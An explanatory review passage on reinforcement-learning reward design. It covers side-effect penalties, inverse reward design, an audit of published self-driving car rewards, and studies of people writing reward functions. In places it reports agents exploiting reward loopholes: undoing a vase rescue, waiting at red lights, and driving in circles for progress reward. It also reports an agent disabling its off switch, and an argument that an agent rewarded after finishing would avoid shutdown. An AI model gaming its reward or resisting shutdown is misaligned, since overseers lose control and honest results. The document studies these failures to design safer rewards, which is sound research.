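Like the penalty Carey considered for changes in users' opinions, a general penalty on distance from the baseline can give the agent a reason to keep the world near the baseline or return it there. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this with two conveyor belts. One carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent has a separate task elsewhere in the room. The other carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The table shows what the agent did under relative reachability when the measure accounted for journey times.

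| Baseline | Meaning | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Takes it away from the customer | Rescues it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Leaves it alone | Rescues it, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leaves it alone | Rescues it |

If the baseline is the starting state, a customer who eats the sushi makes that state unreachable, so the agent gains by interfering. The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, in which case the vase would have broken. An intact vase therefore counts as a change for as long as it survives, so the agent gains by undoing the rescue once it has collected its reward. Similarly, an agent that prevented an outbreak by imposing a lockdown would be penalised every day the town remained healthier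 than it would have been without the lockdown.

The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalises each action only once, but it also removes the incentive to clean up. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops, which would let the wind knock over a vase. The agent incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not cancel the penalty.

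Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that under this baseline the car would incur no penalty for spilling coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a safer default, such as following the road, but the default has to suit the task.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards the agent for remaining able to perform tasks it might receive later, and uses a baseline to filter out changes that the agent did not cause. It includes a proof that, in a world without chance events, the baseline leaves the agent no incentive to interfere with those changes. As a different remedy for agents that undo their own work, the paper proposes writing the task reward so that the agent earns it in every state where the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues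 object that such an agent would keep earning reward after finishing its task, and so would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

The choice of distance measure can cause harm under any baseline. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is rewarded for production and penalised for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a lot of harmless oxygen, while another produces a little toxic waste. The penalty favours the toxic reaction because it produces less waste, and making the penalty larger or smaller only determines whether the plant runs at all. To fix this, the designer would have to specify which waste is harmful, but a general penalty was supposed to make such detail unnecessary.

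The weight is also hard to choose. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 but ends the run, so the agent can no longer achieve any of the extra goals. The net reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, and when λ is above 1 the agent never finishes. The problem also occurs with penalties for specific behaviour. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for completing the task, never completed it. Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight for each gridworld using a true score that the agent could not see. Their successes therefore show what a well-chosen weight can achieve, but not how easily a designer would find one.

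### Side-effect penalties in a larger world

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is practical only in tiny worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. The paper noted that side-effect penalties needed more research before they could work in such large, changing worlds.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then adapted AUP to this game. The agent earns a reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and the researchers count damage to green patterns, which are not part of that reward. They used a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares the agent with one trained the same way but without the penalty.

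| Task | Damage to green patterns | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP reduced damage on every task, but by very different amounts. The higher rewards are surprising for a penalty that discourages change, and the researchers suggest that it may have acted as reward shaping. They tested the agents on their training levels, and damage tended to increase as they added levels. When they raised the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

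Another experiment penalised any difference from the starting state. With this penalty, the agent did less damage than with AUP in the pattern-removal task and in the task with many green cells. But when new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. The cells kept changing whatever the agent did, so the penalty probably distracted it more than it guided it.

Like AUP, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing, but it penalises only harmful effects. In the earlier gridworlds, penalising only losses led the agent to disable its off switch.

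### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes the agent uncertain about its reward instead of adding a penalty. A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. The agent should therefore rely on the reward in similar situations and be less certain of it elsewhere.

Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

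P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return in training)

The average is over the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and a higher β means a more skilled designer. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible true reward from the written reward.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and the target, so she does not think about lava. Rewards that give lava a weight of +10, 0 or −10 would all have produced the same behaviour on those maps. The written reward is therefore not evidence for any one of these weights over the others, and if they were equally likely beforehand, they still are.

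Now the robot encounters lava. Each step has a reward of −1, and the robot can take a four-step route that crosses two squares of lava or an eight-step detour over dirt. The table shows the return under each possible weight.

| Route | Lava is worth +10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | +16 | −4 | −24 | −4 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

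A robot that takes the written reward literally gives lava a weight of 0 and crosses it. A robot that averages over the possible rewards also crosses it, so uncertainty alone does not help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour around the lava.

In the experiments, lava covered 5% of each test map and never appeared in training. Robots using this method entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only raw measurements of each square. The task was much harder for both kinds of robot when the reward relied on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

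The method can also help when two quantities always moved together in training. Suppose officials tested the lockdown reward in a simulator where stores could close only at a stricter stage. A penalty on closures might have led to the same policy as a slightly larger penalty on the stage, so the agent could not tell from the reward whether the officials minded closures themselves. If the town later allowed the agent to close stores by special order, a cautious agent would avoid using this power freely, but only if the candidate rewards it considered included a penalty on closures. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly if the true reward is not among the candidates.

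Caution about unfamiliar things can also make a robot avoid good ones. The robot in the table would take the same detour if the unknown squares were gold, because its calculation would be the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it could ask the designer instead of always assuming the worst.

Inverse reward design does not protect against a reward that was already wrong in training, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. The traffic agent rewarded for average speed blocked the on-ramp in the simulator where it trained. An agent using inverse reward design would assume that the designer chose this reward because it worked well there, and would treat the blocked ramp as evidence that long waits did not matter.

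## A review of published reward functions for self-driving cars

Most of the simulation experiments used reward functions with deliberate faults. To see what designers write when they are trying to get a reward right, Knox and colleagues (2023) examined other researchers' published reward functions for self-driving cars. Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues could test gave a higher return for crashing halfway to the destination than for staying parked.

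### Nineteen papers and eight checks

The review covers 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They include every such paper that the team had found in leading robotics and machine learning venues when the survey began, plus some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. The results describe published research and may not apply to commercial cars.

The team arbitrarily picked 10 of the 19 papers to study closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, the length of a time step, the conditions that end a run and the discount factor (a number that shrinks later rewards). The team got the missing details for the other nine by writing to their authors. Such details can change what a reward encourages. For example, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up ten times as fast when steps last 0.1 seconds as when they last a second.

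Knox and colleagues then applied eight checks:

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged |
| Preference order | A worse trajectory with a higher return than one that people agree is better |
| Risk tolerance | A return that favours driving even when the risk of a crash is unacceptable |
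| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that agents learn because it raises the return |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but are not in the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights that the designer adjusted until the agent behaved well |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, time step, discount factor or end of a run |

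Failing any of the first five checks identifies a problem, while failing any of the last three is a warning. In the 2021 version of the review, a missing attribute was only a warning.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The check on preference order needs only two trajectories and some addition. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives a simple example in which a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for a crash. It makes four steps of progress and then crashes, while another car stays parked:

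crash: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3

parked: 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0

The drive that ends in a crash has the higher return, although nobody would want the car to set off if it was certain to crash. Raising the crash penalty to 5 would correct the ranking for this drive, but not for one with ten steps of progress before the crash. When progress earns reward at every step and a crash incurs one fixed penalty, the reward from a long enough drive always exceeds the penalty.

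Knox and colleagues compared the same two outcomes under the rewards from nine of the ten papers they studied closely. They left out the tenth because cars apparently could not collide in its simulator. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing game, which the team said should not have to meet real-world safety standards. They did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside the close study, but judged that a similar proportion would fail.

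The table shows their estimates for five of the rewards.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town streets | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town streets, with a target speed | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |

On the roundabout, a car travelling at 5 metres per second earns a reward of about 5 every tenth of a second, so the crash penalty of 10 cancels the reward from only 0.2 seconds of driving. The penalty would have to be about 66 times as large to reverse the ranking. In the last row, the reward penalises any difference between the car's speed and a target speed. This term is presumably meant to keep traffic moving, but it makes standing still far worse than crashing. The estimates depend on assumptions about route lengths and speeds,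 though small changes to these would not close such wide gaps.

### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still encourage reckless driving. In another of Knox's examples, reaching the destination earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving it earns more than leaving it parked.

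To find out how much risk a reward accepts, Knox and colleagues calculated its indifference point. This is the probability p of reaching the destination at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) ÷ (G(success) − G(crash))

At this point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. Each crash also adds half a trip, because the car crashes halfway, so

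kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

The intersection reward in the first row of the table gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash after 10 steps returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit returns −1. The indifference point is therefore

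p = (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

The reward favours driving as long as the car makes more than about five successful crossings per crash. The route is about 0.02 km long, so the threshold is (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision. This calculation ignores discounting, but including the study's discount factor of 0.99 would raise the result only to about 0.14 km.

The time limit also affects how much risk is worth taking under this reward. The same study allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the car's view was blocked. With that limit and everything else unchanged, waiting would return −3 instead of −1, and the reward would favour driving at anything above 0.05 km per collision. With a limit longer than about 200 seconds, waiting would score worse than crashing. A small penalty for delay can therefore encourage risk-taking as well as promptness.

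In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem when a stationary obstacle blocks a car's route. A human driver would wait, but the agent may drive into the obstacle because the penalties for waiting eventually exceed the penalty for a collision. Their own reward function has no penalty for running out of time.

Under the only other reward to pass the preference check, a car could crash once per 1.02 km and still score as well as a parked one. (The 1.02 km figure includes the speed-dependent part of the crash penalty, which the article's printed crash return of −515.71 omits.) Knox and colleagues estimated that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has about one collision per 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The seven that failed the preference check set no limit on risk, since even a certain crash scored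 higher than staying parked.

The comparison with human drivers is rough. The human figures include only collisions reported to the police, and they average over all driving, while intersections are among the more dangerous places on a route. But these differences do not easily explain a 2,000-fold gap, and few people would accept one crash for every five crossings.

One remedy is a larger crash penalty. To raise the required distance to 2,000 km per collision, the intersection reward would need a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. An agent that still drives badly might then learn never to move. *DriveMind* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the reward consists only of a collision penalty and the best policy is often to stand still. Such a reward passes the preference check but is useless for driving. Knox also lists clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range, as a trap.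 With a range of −1 to 1, a penalty of a million is reduced to 1.

Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can stop an agent from learning, but they do not think this justifies making the true reward lenient. Designers could instead start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a low collision weight and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) similarly changes the weights on collisions, progress and several other terms during training.

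### Rewards for a way of driving

Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used reward shaping, 2 arguably did and 4 did not. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to pass other vehicles or keep away from them, and discouraged leaving the centre of the lane, overlapping with the oncoming lane and having the turn signal on. These are rules of thumb about good driving, and each has exceptions. For instance, a car may need to enter the oncoming lane to avoid a child.

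The lane-change penalty that discourages moving away from an erratic pedestrian comes from a reward with three terms. The car earns 1 for every two-second step, loses reward for departing from its desired speed, and loses 0.01 for each lane change. No term covers collisions or near misses, so moving to a safer, farther lane earns nothing to offset the 0.01. In the highway reward, the car earns 0.5 for each overtake and loses 10 for a collision, so 20 overtakes make up for a crash.

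Real goals can conflict too. For example, a penalty on fuel use discourages a car from accelerating, even out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that a correctly weighted trade between two real goals can improve the overall result, whereas shaping can lead the agent to give up something people want for something they don't. Suppose that accelerating uses an extra 5 cents of fuel and avoids a one in 1,000 chance of a $20,000 crash. Avoiding that risk saves $20 on average, so a car with the right weights will accelerate. If the chance is one in 10 million, the average saving is only 0.2 cents, and the car is right to save fuel. But being in the centre of the lane has no value of its own, so a car gains nothing by accepting extra danger to stay there.

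This argument depends on the weights being right and on knowing which goals are real. Even with a simple rule, it can be hard to know whether the goal is real. One paper's reward function included a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane, which is the law in some American states and only a habit in others.

Some forms of shaping are safe, in the sense that they do not change which policies are best. The best known is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives each situation a score, called its potential, and the agent receives the change in potential at every step. Without discounting,

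extra reward = potential of the next situation − potential of the current situation

If the potential is minus the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, swerving one metre to avoid a pedestrian adds −1 to the reward and returning adds +1, for a total of zero. An ordinary penalty for being off-centre would have lowered the total reward. Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the last minus the first. If every run ends at the same potential, shaping adds the same amount whatever the agent does along the way. Knox warns that designers often overlook the assumptions behind the guarantee, including that the agent stores a separate value for each situation in a table instead of using a neural network.

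Designers can also reduce the shaping reward to zero during training, so that only the true reward remains at the end. Either way, Knox and colleagues recommend defining the shaping reward separately and reporting the return with and without it. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated the two or discussed a safety guarantee. Only one discussed the harm shaping could do, noting that its racing cars did not take the best line because they always steered toward the middle of the track.

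### Missing and redundant outcomes

Knox and colleagues checked for missing attributes by assuming that a complete driving reward would cover progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. All ten rewards they studied closely omitted at least one. For example, a reward for progress that omits passenger experience gives the car no incentive to avoid uncomfortably harsh acceleration.

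The team called this exercise highly subjective, partly because a reward function can account for an outcome without having a separate term for it. One of the ten reward functions penalised acceleration and travel time, which together might roughly account for fuel. The finding therefore shows that the reward functions were incomplete, but not that a car would do worse on every outcome they left out.

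A reward can include an outcome and still measure it poorly. Suppose a reward counts the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest both average 0.5, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes.

Adding terms to fill the gaps can create redundancy. Their example is a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, so damage to the car counts twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car must hit either a wall or a parked motorcycle. Hitting the wall does 10 units of damage to the car and harms nobody else. Hitting the motorcycle does 1 unit of damage to the car and 12 to the motorcycle.

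| Collision | Actual harm | Penalty with the car's damage counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 10 | 20 |
| Motorcycle | 13 | 14 |

Hitting the wall is the better choice, but the redundant penalty favours hitting the motorcycle. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs, and counting repairs only once. Abouelazm and colleagues avoided a similar overlap. Some earlier work had treated following too closely as a passenger comfort issue, but they left it out of their comfort term because their risk term already covered it.

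Knox and colleagues also propose measuring every outcome in money, which would remove the need for arbitrary weights between quantities in different units. Even the risk of death can be priced, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Breaking the law is harder to price because the penalties include fines, lost time and possibly prison, and because it also affects other people.

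### Loopholes and trial and error

A common loophole lets a car drive in circles and collect a reward for progress on every lap. Knox and colleagues suggest testing for loopholes by taking a trajectory with some bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two trajectories' returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour.

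Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already found and removed them. The designers described their process for eight of the papers, and in every case they had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the agent drove well enough. A reward tuned this way may suit only one training algorithm and simulator, and later experiments on trial-and-error design confirmed this risk. Knox and colleagues accept the practice for adjusting a separate shaping reward, or when designers learn something new about what they want by watching the agent.

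### Newer driving rewards

There appears to be no comparable audit of driving rewards from 2025 and 2026. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no general method for validating driving rewards except these eight checks, and argued that checking by hand for every unintended incentive is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. Shi and Knox still listed redundant terms and mismatched preferences as common pitfalls in 2026. Several recent papers do print enough of their rewards for readers to run some of the checks.

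The reward function in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. Under these penalties alone, hitting a car scores better than swerving onto an empty verge, and hitting a pedestrian scores the same as swerving onto the verge. Most people would presumably disagree with both rankings.

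*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a collision penalty that rises with speed. The fixed part of the penalty varies between 0 and 3 during training, so the largest penalty at 10 metres per second (assuming those are the units) is 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4. If a crash ends the trip, a parked car earns 0 and the smaller terms are ignored, the reward correctly ranks reaching the goal above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. But even with the largest penalty, driving earns more on average than staying parked if the car reaches its goal more than four times per crash. That is slightly more lenient than the intersection reward from 2018.

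*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A collision sets the return for the whole stretch to −5, so the car's earlier progress in that stretch cannot offset the crash.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists shaping rewards for heading alignment and smooth steering among those in common use. It also describes a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a car could collect indefinitely by staying parked.

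### From the formula to the trained car

The checks show which outcomes a reward favours, but not what an agent will learn. Seven rewards favoured a crash over staying parked, but agents trained on them did not necessarily learn to crash. Of the eight closely studied papers that used reward shaping, only three reported the agent's return. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a car crashed because the reward encouraged it or because training had not found a better policy.

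Even large changes to the formula may matter little in practice. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), changing the weights had only a minor effect on a planner's performance, but removing terms noticeably reduced it. Other changes have effects that would be hard to predict from the formula. When Abouelazm and colleagues added their risk term, which penalises getting too close to other vehicles and obstacles, collisions at moderately busy intersections fell from 35.5% of runs to 19.6%. But the share of runs in which the car left the road rose from 0.2% to 7.3%. This share rose similarly in heavy traffic, which they describe as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task.

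In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a loophole in a popular driving reward that closely resembles one in the review. The reward function encourages the car to match a desired speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car waiting there earns the full speed reward with no risk of a collision. Some agents learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but fully trained agents still slowed down as they approached green lights. The loophole increased the agents' reward because the simulator's lights stayed red for a long time and green only briefly, which can't be learned from the reward function.

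Their own reward awards up to 100 points for completing the route and subtracts 1 for a collision, which also ends the run. It fails the preference check too, because a car that crashes halfway scores 49 and a parked car scores 0. Yet the agent trained on it had the fewest collisions of the three reinforcement learning agents they compared, with about a seventh as many vehicle collisions as the agent trained on the popular reward.

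If this agent crashes halfway, it receives the 1-point penalty and loses the 50 points it could still have earned. It therefore avoids collisions mainly to complete the route. This incentive is strong as long as the car can find a safe way forward. But if its only options were to wait forever or take a 30% risk of crashing, going ahead would gain it an average of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 1 = 34.7 points, so the reward would favour taking the risk.

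The pressure to avoid collisions also weakens as the remaining route gets shorter. Jaeger and colleagues saw this in a second simulator, where each run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. With little or no route left to lose, agents drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. The researchers solved this by adding a constant reward for every step the car survived.

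## Studies of people writing reward functions

The driving papers show which rewards designers settled on, but not how they chose them or why they missed the faults. To find out, researchers have watched people write, tune and choose reward functions for small tasks. Even experts often pick numbers that each look sensible but, added up over a run, give the wrong behaviour a higher total reward.

### How experts design rewards

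Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. Most judged a reward by watching the agent or plotting its performance. Only two scored example trajectories, although several of the eight checks for driving rewards depend on comparing trajectories. Trial and error can reveal only the faults that the agent exploits in training.

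The team then observed 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, as they designed a reward for a task called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

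Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the true score for each combination and the numbers two participants chose.

| Situation | True score | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
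| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Thirst does not affect the true score, so an agent trained on that score drinks only so that it can eat. This indirect incentive was enough for every available algorithm to learn the task. Even so, 97% of participants added reward shaping, such as a reward for not being thirsty.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards favoured the right behaviour. In the harder version, with food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the experts had written a reward that failed. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each reward instead of training an agent, so bad luck in training can't explain the failures. Rewards failed the harder version more often on the larger grid, with 8 failures among the first 12 participants, who used a 36-square grid, and 8 among the other 18, who used a 16-square grid.

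### Adding up one participant's reward

Participant 25 ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match its rank. Most participants (83%) reasoned like this at some point, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate over a run.

To see what goes wrong, suppose that food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller grid. Suppose also that drinking always ends thirst and that thirst returns after exactly ten steps, which is the average. The agent can walk to the food, eat once, walk back thirsty and drink, which takes 20 steps. Under Participant 25's reward, this earns

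(9 × 0.3) + 1 − (9 × 1) + 0.3 = −5

If the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking for 20 steps, it earns

20 × 0.3 = 6

The agent therefore never eats, and its true score is zero. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy for this reward is to keep drinking indefinitely. A step of eating earns 0.7 more than a step of waiting at the water, but each thirsty step earns 1.3 less, and the walk back takes nine thirsty steps. Participant 25's reward function had made drinking, previously a means, worthwhile in itself.

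Participant 23's reward works when food and water are three steps apart but not when they are nine steps apart. At three steps, the agent has time to eat for seven steps before thirst returns. The 14-step round trip earns 8.85, compared with 7 for staying at the water, so the agent eats. At nine steps, the round trip earns 5.55 and staying at the water earns 10, so the agent stays there. A designer who tested this reward only on neighbouring corners would not notice the problem. During the session, Participant 23 pointed out that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but the chosen reward still has this flaw.

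Shaping does not have to cause this problem. In an earlier version of the task, Singh, Lewis and Barto found that the best reward gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. The smaller penalty encourages the agent to drink, but it still loses reward while it waits at the water.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also lead to what Booth and colleagues call overfitting, where a reward suits only one learning algorithm. To look for it, they took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, and trained three standard algorithms on every reward each person had tried. They found that 15 of the 22 (68%) had rejected a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of the algorithms. One participant tried a reward that kept an agent fed for an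 average of about 28 steps per training run, then submitted one that kept it fed for an average of 0.2 steps with the same algorithm.

The 68% figure may overstate the problem. The team defines an overfitted reward as one that does better than an alternative with the designer's algorithm but worse across a wider range of algorithms. They tested participants' rewards without each participant's own algorithm and settings, so the results can't show whether a reward suited one algorithm or was a poor choice in general. The threshold for a clear difference was also low, at four steps per run.

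A separate experiment without participants gives stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. When they changed the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Some of this may be chance, since each score was an average over only ten agents, but the differences remained when the team retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times. With one reward, agents stayed fed for about 6 steps per run at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8.

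### People without AI training

If experts struggle to write rewards, people without training might do worse, and might find it easier to state a goal. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with 30 people recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Half of them watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, then specified each behaviour both as a goal and as a reward. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward gave points for taking an action while a fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

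The table shows the share of correct answers in this study and in two follow-ups.

| Version | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also showed when facts became false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The low figure for goals in the main study came mostly from people who listed intermediate steps, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put it down by the end. Clearer videos removed most of the gap, which suggests that people were about equally good at specifying goals and rewards. They still found goals less work. In the main study, rewards took 149 seconds on average and goals took 82, and people rated rewards as more mentally demanding (12.7 against 9.4 out of 20). Both differences were significant in paired t-tests, although the tests treated each person's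 three answers as independent.

The other 15 people saw a finished specification and predicted the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, with no significant difference in mental demand or time. However, they only had to pick the right video from three. A designer checking for indirect incentives has to think of the unwanted behaviour without being shown any options, which is much harder.

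These results do not mean that novices write better rewards than the experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study. Rani and colleagues used tasks without chance events, in which an agent could not get stuck in a loop, so Participant 25's mistake was impossible. They also counted a reward as correct if it reproduced the behaviour in one video, while Booth and colleagues required it to work in every layout.

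### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Since people find it hard to add up rewards in their heads, a tool could do the sums and compare the result with what they want. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same set by return, and the measure compares the two rankings pair by pair:

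TAC = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward and in the person's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the measure with Knox's example of a reward that ranks a risky car above a parked one. The measure can rank mixtures of good and bad trips, such as the risky car's, by their average return.

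| Outcome | Person's ranking | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 1st | 10 |
| Stays parked | 2nd | 0 |
| Crashes on one trip in ten | 3rd | 4 |
| Crashes | 4th | −50 |

Four items make six pairs. The person's ranking and the reward's ranking match on five of them and differ on whether staying parked is better than the risky car, so TAC is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. If the designer changed the return for a crash to −90, the risky car would average 0 and tie with the parked one, and TAC would rise to 5 ÷ √(6 × 5) = 0.91. With any larger penalty, TAC would be 1.

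The same paper tested whether the measure helps people choose between rewards. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty task and had to pick the one in each pair that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each person made four choices with each kind of help.

| Help | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
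| Also TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also TAC and a plot comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Both improvements in choice were significant in Wilcoxon signed-rank tests (p = 0.01 and p = 0.006), as were both reductions in workload. Nine of the 11 people voted one of the TAC versions the most useful. People also seemed to choose faster with TAC, but the difference was not significant, and the comparison leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

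The choices were easier than they sound. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward gave a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, as Participant 25's did, and the better one never did. Agents trained on those 11 worse rewards were fed for fewer than 2 steps in 200. The study therefore shows that TAC helps people avoid a reward that fails almost completely, but it gives little evidence on whether TAC helps them choose between two plausible ones. The "expert" ranking also came from the true score, so it lacked the inconsistency of a real person's judgements.

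### Tuning eight weights

Setting weights from scratch is closer to what designers do. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land on a pad. Everyone saw 15 pairs of videos, which video in each pair an expert preferred, and each video's return under their current weights. Six people, chosen at random, also saw the TAC, updated after every change. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward.

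| TAC of final reward | Did the person see TAC? | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 0% |

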